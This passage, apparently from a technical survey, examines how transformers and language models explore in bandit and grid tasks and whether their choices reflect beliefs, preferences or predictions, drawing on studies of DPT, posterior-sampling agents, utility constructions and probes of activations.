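- the arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show,
- the description was neutral or hinted at the need to explore,
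- the history was a list of every pull or a summary with each arm's pull count and average reward,
- the model named one arm or gave a probability for each,
- the model answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

Most runs lasted 100 pulls, with 10 or 20 runs per design. These were too few for rewards alone to separate good agents from bad ones. An agent that always chose the best arm would earn 60 on average and a random one 44. Most agents fall between the two, and luck moves a single run's total by about 5 in either direction. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two patterns that predict long-term failure. In a *suffix failure*, the model never picks the best arm again after some point in the run. In a *uniform-like failure*, it keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and so never uses what it has learned.

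Almost every combination of model and prompt showed one or the other. In a longer test of 500 pulls, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had suffix failures in more than 60 per cent of its 20 runs. Like the greedy algorithm, it either found the best arm or abandoned it after a few pulls.

The only combination that produced good exploration was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at exploration, summarised the history and asked for written reasoning. Over 40 runs of 200 pulls each, it had very few suffix failures and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. When the prompt listed every pull instead of summarising them, GPT-4 failed to explore well.

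The counts and averages in the summary are the sufficient statistic for this bandit, so part of the inference was already done. GPT-4 still had to choose an arm, but it no longer had to extract these figures from a long list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such summaries are much harder to write for complex tasks. With many arms or situations, for example, each average may rest on only a few pulls.

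The successful version of GPT-4 earned as much reward as a Thompson sampler, but it was not one. The researchers had set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so it always gave the same answer to the same history. A Thompson sampler would sometimes pull one arm and sometimes another, so GPT-4 was closer to UCB in this respect.

### Posterior sampling as a set of instructions

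Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that language models might need special training to explore in complex tasks. One form of such training makes the model imitate a bandit algorithm, which is AD's approach applied to language models. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, object that agents which emulate the output of classic algorithms, as in work by Nie and colleagues (2024), remain limited to the problems those algorithms can handle. They instead keep the posterior-sampling algorithm PSRL as a fixed procedure and have language models carry out its steps:

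1. one model reads a written description of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes down one plausible hypothesis about the task,
2. a second model acts as would be best if that hypothesis were true, until the episode ends,
3. a third model reads the record of the episode and revises the description.

The description replaces the posterior, though Arumugam and Griffiths distinguish it from a true posterior. It can cover tasks for which nobody could write down a probability distribution, and its wording affects how carefully the models keep track of evidence. When Arumugam and Griffiths described the unknown dynamics as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for the probabilities of several outcomes, the updating model tended to count how often each transition had occurred. But the revisions need not follow Bayes' rule, and Falck and colleagues had found clear departures from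 it in earlier models.

Arumugam and Griffiths used GPT-4o for all three steps of the procedure in most experiments. In one environment with random transitions, GPT-4o's regret grew at a constant rate. When they replaced it with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, regret fell to about the level of ordinary PSRL. The procedure was the same, so the difference came from how well the models carried out its steps. In larger environments with random transitions, performance eventually deteriorated, which they attribute partly to poor planning.

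They also tested the method on Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden five-letter word and learn after each guess which letters are right. The hidden word determines everything else in the task, so the description only needs to track which words remain possible. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) cites the regret curves from this game as evidence that the agent can collect its own data in a difficult language task.

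Wordle also shows the limits of the procedure, because a posterior sampler only guesses words that could be the answer. If the remaining candidates are *fight*, *light*, *might*, *night*, *right*, *sight* and *tight*, guessing them one by one takes four guesses on average. A Bayes-optimal player could first guess *films*, which can't be the answer but tests four of the possible first letters at once, and would then need about 2.4 guesses in total. *Films* is like the revealing action in the bandit with ten arms, and language models that follow PSRL faithfully will never choose it.

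### Where the exploration comes from

DPT's exploration depends on its training labels and on sampling actions from its output. With optimal labels, it explores about as well as Thompson sampling. With arbitrary labels, it still varies its choices but learns nothing useful from them. SPICE explores even with arbitrary labels because its designers wrote the UCB rule by hand. Without that rule, it would choose the action with the highest posterior mean, as it does offline.

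GPT-4's weights were the same whether it explored or failed, so the prompt made the difference. Without the summary, GPT-4 failed even when it had the hint to explore and could reason in writing. An instruction can therefore bring out exploration only if the model can also work out what it doesn't yet know.

Changing a network's instructions can also change what it tries, even when they don't call for exploration. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) rewrite a robot's instructions between attempts but not during them, which they compare to posterior sampling. One robot picked up a mug when told to "close the microwave", but pushed the door shut when told to push. The robot's network did not need to represent any uncertainty about the task, because another model chose the instructions.

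In Arumugam and Griffiths's three-model agent, exploration depends on asking the first model for a *plausible* hypothesis. If that model always gave the most probable one, the agent would act greedily, even with a perfect description of the remaining uncertainty.

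## Why the same behaviour can be read as belief or as preference

An agent that switches arms after a failure may have lowered its estimate of the first arm, or it may prefer to switch after failures. Laskin and colleagues call any policy an algorithm if it depends on a history long enough to span learning updates, so they don't have to choose between these explanations. A Thompson sampler, an agent that switches out of habit and a very large lookup table all fit that definition. To explain why such a policy responds to the past as it does, we have to attribute something more to the agent, and there are at least three candidates for what that is.

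### Beliefs, values or predictions

In the two-arm example, after two rewards from arm A, the network pulls B with probability 0.25. If A then gives no reward, that probability rises to 0.40.

The great advantage of the belief reading, in which the aim stays fixed and the estimates change, is that it needs few assumptions. A uniform prior, Bayes' rule and Thompson's rule together produce these two probabilities and the correct probability for every longer record.

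On the preference reading, the agent simply values a pull of B more after A has failed. This sounds contrived for a bandit problem, but it is often the right account of people's choices. When two friends take turns paying for lunch, for example, who pays depends on who paid last time, even though neither friend is learning anything from it. Some formulas also fit both readings. UCB's designers gave rarely pulled arms a bonus to account for uncertainty, but an agent that preferred such arms for their own sake could use the same formula.

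On the prediction reading, the network only estimates what an expert would do and has no aim. This reading is strongest for DPT, because Lee and colleagues trained it only to make such predictions. If they had labelled each bandit with its *worst* arm instead, an ideal network would draw the same conclusions about the arms, but after A's two rewards it would give B a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.25. It would then be as effective at avoiding reward as DPT is at obtaining it. The rule that turns DPT's predictions into actions, either by sampling or by taking the most probable arm, also lies outside the network.

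A defender of the belief reading can reply that this hardly matters once the network acts. DPT's labels were the best arms, so it pursues reward just as it would if it wanted reward. The prediction reading is also less natural for RL², which had no expert to predict. But good play can't rule that reading out, since Duan and colleagues trained a network only to predict the Gittins rule's choices, and it played almost optimally.

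### Values over histories fit any policy

Take any deterministic policy π, however odd, and give each complete history h a utility of

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, while an agent with any chance of departing from π gets less than 1 on average. So π maximises expected utility, whatever behaviour it prescribes. This holds for an agent that always abandons an arm after a reward and for one that pulls A first and B on every later pull.

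In a two-armed bandit with three pulls and rewards of 0 or 1, an agent can face 21 records before a pull: one empty record, four with one pull and sixteen with two. This gives 2²¹ deterministic policies, or about two million. Each maximises a utility function of its own, so the preference reading excludes none of them.

AI safety researchers know this construction from a debate about coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices do not maximise some expected utility can end up defeating its own preferences, for example by paying to trade in a circle. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected when some people inferred from these arguments that a sufficiently advanced AI would pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates his reason, which is that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks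 the resulting history above all others. A robot that only twitches is coherent in this sense, but nobody would call it goal-directed.

The replies to Shah mostly dispute the importance of his construction rather than the construction itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls his argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

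Both sides can be right, because the formula allows any values but training may rule out many of them. An agent that valued going round in circles for its own sake would score badly in any training that counted later rewards. This pressure applies to RL², but not directly to DPT or AD, because their losses don't measure outcomes. The best argument against strange values over histories is therefore weakest for the networks that most resemble posterior samplers.

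The belief reading is a restricted version of the preference reading, because total reward is one way of valuing histories. Under the belief reading, histories can be ranked only by their total reward, so every other effect of the past must be explained as evidence.

The construction needs a small change to cover random policies. If an agent maximises expected utility and still pulls B a quarter of the time, it must be indifferent between the arms, so its utility doesn't determine how often it pulls B. Counting the agent's random numbers as part of the history makes the policy deterministic, and the construction then works.

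### What the belief reading rules out

The belief reading requires the same behaviour after any two histories that lead to the same posterior and leave the same number of pulls. In a bandit with fixed reward rates, a success on A followed by a failure on B must therefore have the same effect as those results in the opposite order. This reduces the 21 records in the three-pull bandit to 15, because six only reorder others. If the agent breaks ties consistently, that leaves 2¹⁵ deterministic policies, or one in 64 of the original two million. The restriction tightens rapidly in longer runs, since 20 pulls can produce about a trillion records but only 1,771 sets of counts.

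Assuming that the agent aims to maximize expected reward rules out more behaviour. Suppose the arms are independent, one pull is left and the agent picks A. If we change one of A's past failures to a success, the agent must still pick A, because the change can't lower A's expected reward. An agent that switched to B would need either a different aim or an unusual belief about how the arms work.

Order must not matter under any prior over bandits with fixed reward rates. Chen and colleagues' networks violated this rule, among others.

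However, the belief reading rules out policies only if we restrict the tasks the agent may believe in. Suppose an agent is certain that, after every record, the arm π would pull pays with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so the better arm depends on the exact record. No sequence of rewards contradicts this belief, and π is optimal if the belief is true. Unrestricted beliefs therefore fit any deterministic policy, just as unrestricted values do.

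The belief reading can avoid this difficulty in a principled way. Researchers know which tasks they used in training, and these included bandits with fixed reward rates but not bandits that secretly follow π. They know this independently of the behaviour to be explained. Defenders of the preference reading would need an equally independent reason to allow some values over histories and forbid others.

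### Trading probability against stakes

Restricting the tasks still doesn't pin down the agent's beliefs. Suppose a prize lies behind either a left or a right door. One agent gives the doors even odds and values the prize at 1 in both places. Another gives them odds of 0.8 to 0.2 but values a prize on the right at 4. A clue then arrives that is twice as likely if the prize is on the left:

| | Even-odds agent | 80–20 agent |
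|---|---|---|
| Probability of left, right | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Value of the prize on the left, right | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Expected value of opening left, right | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Probability of left, right after the clue | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.11 |
| Expected value of opening left, right after the clue | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.44 |

Both agents are indifferent before the clue. Afterwards, both value the left door twice as highly as the right. More clues won't distinguish the agents, because each clue multiplies a door's weight by the same likelihood for both.

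In general, an agent that maximises expected utility ranks its policies by

Σ P(τ) × V(policy, τ),

where V is the average utility that the policy earns in task τ. Multiply the prior probability of each task by any positive number c(τ), rescale the results so that they sum to 1, and divide every utility in that task by c(τ). The sum changes only by a constant factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the example, every policy is worth 1.6 times as much to the 80–20 agent as to the even-odds agent. The two agents therefore also explore in the same way and would pay for the same clues, provided that the cost of a clue, like everything else in the task, counts four times as much to the 80–20 agent when the prize is on the right.

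In a bandit, too, a change in preference can offset a change in belief. A Bayes-optimal agent that seems to have a uniform prior on B's reward rate θ might really have the prior Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 instead of 0.5. It would make the same choices if it valued every payment, from either arm, in proportion to 1/θ, so that payments mattered less to it in bandits where B is good. This would be a peculiar preference, but we could not rule it out from the agent's choices alone.

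Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. The axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility, such as preferring tea to coffee only when it rains, but they allow the rescaling above. So the derived probabilities are unique only under the convention that a prize is worth the same in every state.

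The distinction between belief and preference matters when one person's probabilities should be combined with another's values. For example, a medical decision should rest on the doctor's probabilities and the patient's values, but the doctor's own choices reveal only the product of the doctor's probabilities and the doctor's values.

On one view, two descriptions that yield the same preferences describe the same agent, so there is nothing more to know. A draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, rejects this view and holds that such descriptions can differ psychologically if they represent the agent's degrees of belief very differently. If so, facts about the agent's psychology might determine which description is correct even when its choices do not.

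Even the training objective may not settle whether a network trained on total reward is acting on a belief or a preference. Suppose researchers train one network on equal numbers of left-door and right-door tasks, with a prize of 1 in each. They train another on 80 per cent left-door tasks with a prize of 1 and 20 per cent right-door tasks with a prize of 4. If the networks observe only whether they found a prize, and not its size, the two objectives differ only by a factor of 1.6, so the same weights are ideal for both. It would then be arbitrary to say that the ideal network considers the left door more likely or the right door more important.

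Both agents in the table treat the clue as evidence of the same strength, 2:1 in favour of the left. We can therefore still infer from a Bayes-optimal agent's choices how its beliefs respond to evidence, but we can't infer how confident it was to begin with unless we also make an assumption about the stakes.

### Simplicity doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a wider version of the problem. It splits a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, so dividing behaviour between belief and preference is one case of dividing it between planner and reward. The paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. Researchers can come close to this with a transformer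 because they can run it on any context.

Even with complete knowledge, any reward function fits any policy if we choose the planner to match. Armstrong and Mindermann give three planner–reward pairs that work for every deterministic policy π:

- a planner that follows π regardless of the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything,
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else,
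- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

The pair with no reward resembles the prediction reading. The pair that rewards following π is the same utility over histories as before, but given as a reward at each step. The pair with negative rewards describes an agent that always does what it values least. An observer who saw only the behaviour could therefore call the same agent aimless, perfectly rational or perfectly self-defeating.

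Occam's razor does little to rule out these descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a pair fits π, a short extra instruction computes π from it, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three pairs above. None of the three can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a sensible description also gives one that is about as simple. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before passing it to p.

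The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived language could give any favoured pair a very short name. The authors acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also argue that for humans the sensible description is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it must include the size of every bias. A full account of a person's planner would have to include, for example, how much the final digits of their social security number affect what they would pay for goods. In one experiment these digits did have an effect, and it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

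That part of the argument is much weaker for a hand-written Thompson sampler. A very short program, made up of a prior, Bayes' rule and a count of payments, determines the sampler's behaviour on trillions of histories, so the belief reading is probably about as simple as any description can be. But the degenerate pairs and the reversal of the belief reading are about as simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the belief reading.

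Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People evidently share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. For a trained network, one natural assumption is that its aim resembles what its training rewarded. This is a reasonable starting point for RL². For DPT, it would imply the aim of predicting labels accurately, which is the prediction reading again.

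### What a posterior sampler's choices reveal

In a posterior sampler, a change in stakes cannot substitute for a change in probability. The sampler draws a task from its posterior and takes the best action in that task, regardless of how much is at stake. If the two agents were posterior samplers, the even-odds agent would open each door half the time, and the 80–20 agent would open the left door 80 per cent of the time. A sampler's action frequencies therefore show the probability that each action is best, and this remains true under any rescaling that leaves the best action in each task unchanged.

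An ideal DPT has the same property, because a label records which action is best but not by how much. If we trained it on the door tasks described earlier, it would open the left door half the time after training on the even set and 80 per cent of the time after training on the 80–20 set. Training for total reward would have the same ideal network for both sets, but training to predict the optimal action would have a different one for each.

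Posterior samplers are this easy to read because they ignore how much each prize is worth, which an agent with an aim ought to care about. Suppose the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.8 and behind the right door with probability 0.2. It is worth 1 on the left and 100, instead of 4, on the right. Opening the left door then earns 0.8 on average and opening the right earns 20. The sampler still opens the left door 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 4.64. No assignment of values to prizes makes the sampler's policy *uniquely* best, because an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better by randomising than by taking its best option every time. Posterior sampling thus fits only a loose form of the belief reading, in which the agent has a standard for what is best in each task and probabilities over the tasks, but does not combine them to compare expected payoffs.

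The sampler could still be seeking the lower reward rate. If it chooses arm B with a share of 0.25, it could be seeking the higher rate and giving B a 0.25 probability of having it, or seeking the *lower* rate and giving B a 0.75 probability of having the higher one. A single history can't distinguish these explanations, but a second history that adds a failure of arm A can. After that failure, a reward-seeking sampler chooses B more often, while a reward-avoiding sampler chooses it less often. A rise in B's share from 0.25 to 0.40 therefore indicates reward-seeking, if we assume that the sampler updates correctly on the tasks it trained on. This argument doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, because that planner doesn't have to pursue its reward sensibly.

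All of this is consistent with the prediction reading. A good forecaster of the labels would also report a share of 0.25 that rises to 0.40, and the indifference to stakes is easier to understand in a forecaster than in an agent that wants the prize.

### A known goal in an unknown place, or a new goal

In Dark Room, the unknown part of the task is the reward's location. Laskin and colleagues treat the goal as missing information about the state, which the agent must infer from rewards. On this belief reading, the agent always wants reward and uses the context to work out where to go. One could also say that the agent gets its goal from the context, which is the preference reading. Before the first reward, the agent has no reason to prefer any particular square, and afterwards it wants to be on the rewarded one. When DPT walks straight to a square that gave reward in its context, its behaviour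 fits both readings. It also fits the prediction reading, on which DPT is working out where an expert would walk.

The two descriptions of Dark Room even use the same numbers. For an agent that believes the goal is on square s with probability P(s | D), each step on that square has an expected reward of

1 × P(s | D).

We can call the number for each square a belief that the square holds the reward or the value of standing on it. In a room of 100 squares, the number starts at 0.01 everywhere. After 40 squares turn out to be empty, it is 1/60 on each of the others. Once the agent finds the reward, the number is 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere.

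The descriptions predict different behaviour when the agent plans a search. Suppose 60 squares remain, the agent has 50 steps left, and it can reach a new square with every step. If it treats the present values as its goal and doesn't foresee that they will change, it values 50 steps on one untried square and a tour of 50 untried squares equally, at 50/60, or 0.83. An agent that knows it is looking for something strongly prefers the tour, which it values at 21.25 because it plans to stop moving as soon as it finds the reward.

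An agent can visit many squares without searching in this sense. If its goals changed after each observation, it would lose interest in each empty square and move on to another, covering much of the room without intending to. A route that the agent chose because it passes through many untried squares is better evidence of searching.

A posterior sampler doesn't choose such routes, because it keeps the same sampled goal square for the whole episode. It acts like an agent that has acquired a goal during each episode, and like one that has revised a belief between episodes. So even if DPT sampled perfectly from the posterior in Dark Room, we could not tell whether the context gives it information about how to achieve a goal it already has or gives it the goal itself.

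The belief reading has a clearer advantage in the version of Dark Room with shuffled actions, where the agent heads for the same corner by different actions in each room. A fixed goal and a changing belief about what each action does explain this easily. To explain it by acquired preferences, we would have to assume that the agent comes to prefer different actions in each room, and that these preferences always happen to lead to the same corner.

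Dong and colleagues' experiments are a harder case than either version because their contexts contain preference labels instead of rewards. The network might treat a label as a clue to which task it is in, or as an instruction about what to value. It would choose the same action either way.

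## Tests that could separate the two readings, and what they have shown

An experiment can count against the preference reading only if the reading's defenders specify how the agent values different histories. A taste for variety is a good candidate. Suppose an agent has fixed estimates of the arms' reward rates, adds 0.05 to an arm's value for each pull since it last chose that arm, and picks the arm with the highest total. With estimates of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, it returns to B after every five pulls of A. Its choices depend on its history and it keeps trying both arms, but it doesn't learn from the rewards because its estimates are fixed.

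Five experiments should turn out differently for this agent and for one that wants only reward and updates its beliefs:

| Experiment | Belief reading | Taste for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the record for one with the same posterior | Same choices | Different choices, if the new record changes when the agent last pulled each arm |
| Reveal the best arm | The agent stops exploring | It keeps going back to neglected arms |
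| Retrain with a different prior | The same record has a different effect | The same record has the same effect |
| Offer information that can't change any decision | The agent declines if the information costs anything | It accepts from time to time |
| Swap the successes and failures in the record | The agent's choices change | No change |

In the two-arm example, where A has given two rewards and B is untried, swapping successes and failures would raise a Thompson sampler's probability of choosing B from 0.25 to 0.75. For the retraining test, researchers could draw reward rates from a prior concentrated near 0.5, such as Beta(10, 10). Two rewards from A would then be weaker evidence that A is better, and an ideal DPT would choose B with probability 0.38.

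### Results of the behavioural tests

Most of the evidence concerns the second test. Lee and colleagues found that DPT takes a direct path to a goal that appears in its context, and Fang and Rajan (2025) obtained a similar result under harder conditions in *From Memories to Maps*. They used DPT's method to train a three-layer transformer on 5-by-5 grids, where the network could recognise each square only by a list of ten random numbers. They drew new numbers for every test grid, started the agent at least six steps from the goal, and gave it the record of an exploratory walk.

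The agent earned almost the maximum return even when that record contained only one visit to the goal. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the agent often took a shorter one through squares that the record didn't include. It took shortcuts in more than 60 per cent of the runs, compared with 2 per cent for a random policy. Neither a preference for varied actions nor a habit of repeating the recorded route would produce such direct routes.

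DPT always took its most probable action in the offline tests, so it could not explore at random there. Its low regret in online bandits is better evidence that exploration fades, because an agent that kept pulling poor arms would have higher regret. Neither result settles whether DPT uses the context to locate a goal it already has or gets the goal itself from the context.

AD also responds to information in its context, since it improved on the demonstrations Laskin and colleagues gave it instead of just continuing them. But Lee and colleagues found that AD did worse than DPT when the context came from a random walk. They explain that AD learns to infer a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one. An agent can therefore fail to exploit the information in its context without any bias toward exploration, because it may be copying an algorithm that would still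 be exploring at that point.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment similar to the swap of successes and failures. They showed the language model Llama 3 70B records of agents learning to cross a small grid and tested how well it predicted each agent's next action. They then replaced the rewards in the records with random ones and left the actions unchanged. Llama's predictions became less accurate, so it had been using the rewards. Its accuracy would have stayed the same if it had only been continuing patterns of actions.

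This experiment is a limited test of the two readings because Llama was predicting another agent's choices, and because random rewards remove information without favoring a different action. Researchers would have to swap good and bad rewards in an agent's own record to find out whether its choices change as they would if it wanted reward.

Wang and colleagues' networks passed the retraining test, since they learned different strategies when trained on linked arms than on independent ones. DPT also responded differently to the same kind of record after training on expert-biased contexts. An ideal copy of UCB would fail this test, but only because UCB has no prior, so, as with the reveal test, failing does not show that an agent has a preference for anything.

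Researchers can adapt the bandit with a revealing action to test whether an agent seeks information it can't use. Once an agent has found the good arm, taking the revealing action again uses up a pull and can't improve any later choice. Wang and colleagues' network took this action once and then kept to the good arm, so it showed no sign of seeking information for its own sake. A posterior sampler would also skip the action here, but because it does so even when the information is useful, the test is informative only about agents that take the action when it can help them.

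In complex tasks, researchers also need a way to tell which actions provide useful information. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) offers a partial solution for games in which the exact posterior can be computed. It counts a step as adding evidence if the step changes that posterior. This measure still counts some steps that provide no useful information, such as those that only refine the estimate of an arm that is certainly not the best.

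### When a failed exchange would point to a preference

The networks that Chen and colleagues tested failed the first test in the table. A preference for variety would explain this, but so would imperfect training, because unusual records hardly affect the training loss.

The failures in Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits look more like accidents of training than general tendencies in how the networks choose. The arms in these bandits are interchangeable, and the test averages the change in each arm's probability over 5,000 bandits. If a network treated all arm numbers alike, the average change would be the same for every arm. Because the changes across arms add up to zero, each average would then be zero, and the network would pass even if it had a strong tendency to vary its choices. The networks failed, so they must have favoured some arm *numbers* over others. For example, sorting the records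 might have raised arm 3's probability and lowered arm 4's. Nothing in the training tasks made one number better than another, so the likely cause is chance, such as the random starting weights.

A failure would be better evidence of a preference if it were stable and systematic and if it reduced the network's reward. A stable failure reappears when researchers retrain the network from different starting weights, and it doesn't shrink as they add training data. A systematic failure follows a rule that predicts the network's choices in new cases, such as returning to the arm it has gone longest without choosing.

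The drop in performance matters because training tends to remove errors that lower reward or increase the loss. Researchers can also use it to check whether the agent gives up reward for the supposed preference at a consistent rate. For example, the agent with a taste for variety gives up 0.2 in expected reward when it returns to B after five pulls of A. If its estimate of A were 0.8 instead of 0.7, it should wait for seven pulls. An approximation error is unlikely to produce this pattern.

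Even a failure with all these features might come from a mistaken belief. An agent that believes reward rates drift becomes less certain about an arm the longer it goes without pulling it. It may therefore keep returning to neglected arms even though this lowers its reward, and it may do so after every training run. Researchers could distinguish this agent from one that prefers variety by showing each agent the current rate of every arm before each pull. The agent that believes in drift would then always choose the best arm, while the other would still return to B.

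### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They usually use a probe, a simple formula fitted to recover a quantity from these numbers. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied probes to small transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

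The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every symbol. In a process with three hidden states, the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from 64 activations in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, to the ideal beliefs. Under this map, the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

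Several checks made it unlikely that the fitting procedure had created the pattern. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

The network's activations also contained more than its prediction of the next symbol. Shai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random symbol. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence considers 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer still does, but now knows that the next symbol is not the random one. In a more complex process with 36 possible beliefs, distances between activations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not differences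 in next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find this pattern, because no single layer contained all of it.

We would learn little from probing DPT for the probability that each arm is best, because an ideal DPT outputs this probability anyway. It would be more useful to probe for how confident the network is. With uniform priors, an ideal DPT gives B a probability of 0.5 both when neither arm has been tried and when each has given 5 rewards in 10 pulls. If A is then pulled once more and fails, B's probability should rise to 0.67 in the first case but only to 0.58 in the second. The network's confidence would therefore predict how it responds to the next result, even though its current choice probabilities are the same in both cases.

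Even if a probe could recover confidence from a network's activations, that would not show that the network uses this information. The number of pulls is part of the input, and a network can retain it without using it. In Mikulik and colleagues' experiments, even untrained recurrent networks often scored well on one measure of whether memory states matched beliefs. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their transformers used the represented beliefs for Bayesian updating. Their transformers also did not have to choose actions.

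A network that does choose actions may organise its computation differently. Fang and Rajan found that their DPT-trained network stored intermediate results at the positions of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to act. It did not gradually update values or plan with a model of the environment, the two standard approaches to reinforcement learning. Because the network stored results at earlier positions, researchers who looked for a belief only at the last position could miss part of the computation.

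### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

To find out whether a quantity affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe the result. Demircan and colleagues did this in a task where, in each episode, Llama went left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. Llama did much better than chance over 30 episodes, the first seven of which used random actions. A model based on Q-learning, which like SARSA learns from temporal-difference (TD) errors, described its choices best. A model that favoured frequently repeated actions described them worse than chance, which is evidence that Llama wasn't simply acting out of habit.

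The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was moderately correlated with the TD error (r = 0.58). When they set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature least correlated with the TD error to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When they instead forced the TD feature to a large negative value, later features also matched the estimated values less well.

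These results are good evidence that Llama used a signal resembling the TD error, but they are not evidence of a posterior, because a TD error can update a single estimate of an action's value without recording how uncertain that estimate is. Such a signal also doesn't show that a network has reward as a goal, since Demircan and colleagues found a similar one when Llama only had to predict a random walk between 15 connected points, with no rewards. Switching off the corresponding feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. They caution that they trained separate autoencoders for each task and that Llama's behaviour matched Q-learning only imperfectly.

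*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find how an agent in a box-moving game represented its plans, then wrote the probes' vectors into the agent's memory. This could make the agent form and carry out a worse plan. The study examined plans, but the same method could test beliefs about an unknown task.

Research on language models shows why the intervention is necessary. In the grid world of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the agent's activations often still contained task-relevant information when it acted poorly. After the agent reasoned in writing, its actions matched its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. Changes in whether its explicit beliefs were correct explained only a small part of the changes in its actions.

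The same researchers found that editing the written reasoning strongly redirected the agent's choices, while editing a hidden representation had much less effect. But that representation predicted how decisive the agent would be, so the weak effect doesn't rule out that the agent's hidden beliefs had an influence.

A network that predicts rewards as well as actions, such as Chen and colleagues' GDPT, would allow a more direct test of whether an edit changes a belief or only a preference. After A has given two rewards, researchers could edit the activations to resemble those after a further failure of A. If the edit changes a belief about A, B's share of choices should rise from 0.25 to 0.40 and the predicted chance of a reward from A should fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If it changes only a preference, the network should choose differently but still predict the same reward from A. The result would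 be less clear if the network computed its actions and reward predictions separately, because an edit could then change the estimate used for one but not the other.

### The Heuristic Transformer

Researchers could avoid searching for a hidden belief by building a network that receives its belief as a separate input. Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa (2026) did this in *Heuristic Transformer*. They first trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into a few random variables, to summarise past transitions as a belief about the task's rewards. They then trained a transformer to predict optimal actions from this belief, the usual context and the current state. In a new task, fresh experience updates both the belief and the context.

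The Heuristic Transformer adapted faster online than DPT in Dark Room and Miniworld. It also outperformed DPT in four simulated robot-control tasks when its training data came from two different learning algorithms. In one of these, a walking task, it scored 3,565 ± 433 against DPT's 3,099 ± 433. The robot tasks vary little, so they are a weak test of inference about an unknown task. Dippel and colleagues say their method is not fully Bayes-optimal, since it models uncertainty about rewards but not about the environment's dynamics.

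An ideal DPT would gain nothing from the extra input or from the predicted rewards in *In-Context Curiosity*. The higher returns suggest that a ready-made summary helps an imperfect network, but they don't show how much the policy relies on the summary when it also has the context.

Researchers could measure this by giving the network a context from a room with the goal in one corner and a belief from a room with the goal in the opposite corner. The corner the agent went to would show whether the belief or the context was guiding its actions. Dippel and colleagues compare returns and do not report a swap like this. The autoencoder learns the separate input from past transitions before the policy is trained, which is a good reason to call it a belief, though it could also be called a goal because it describes where reward is.
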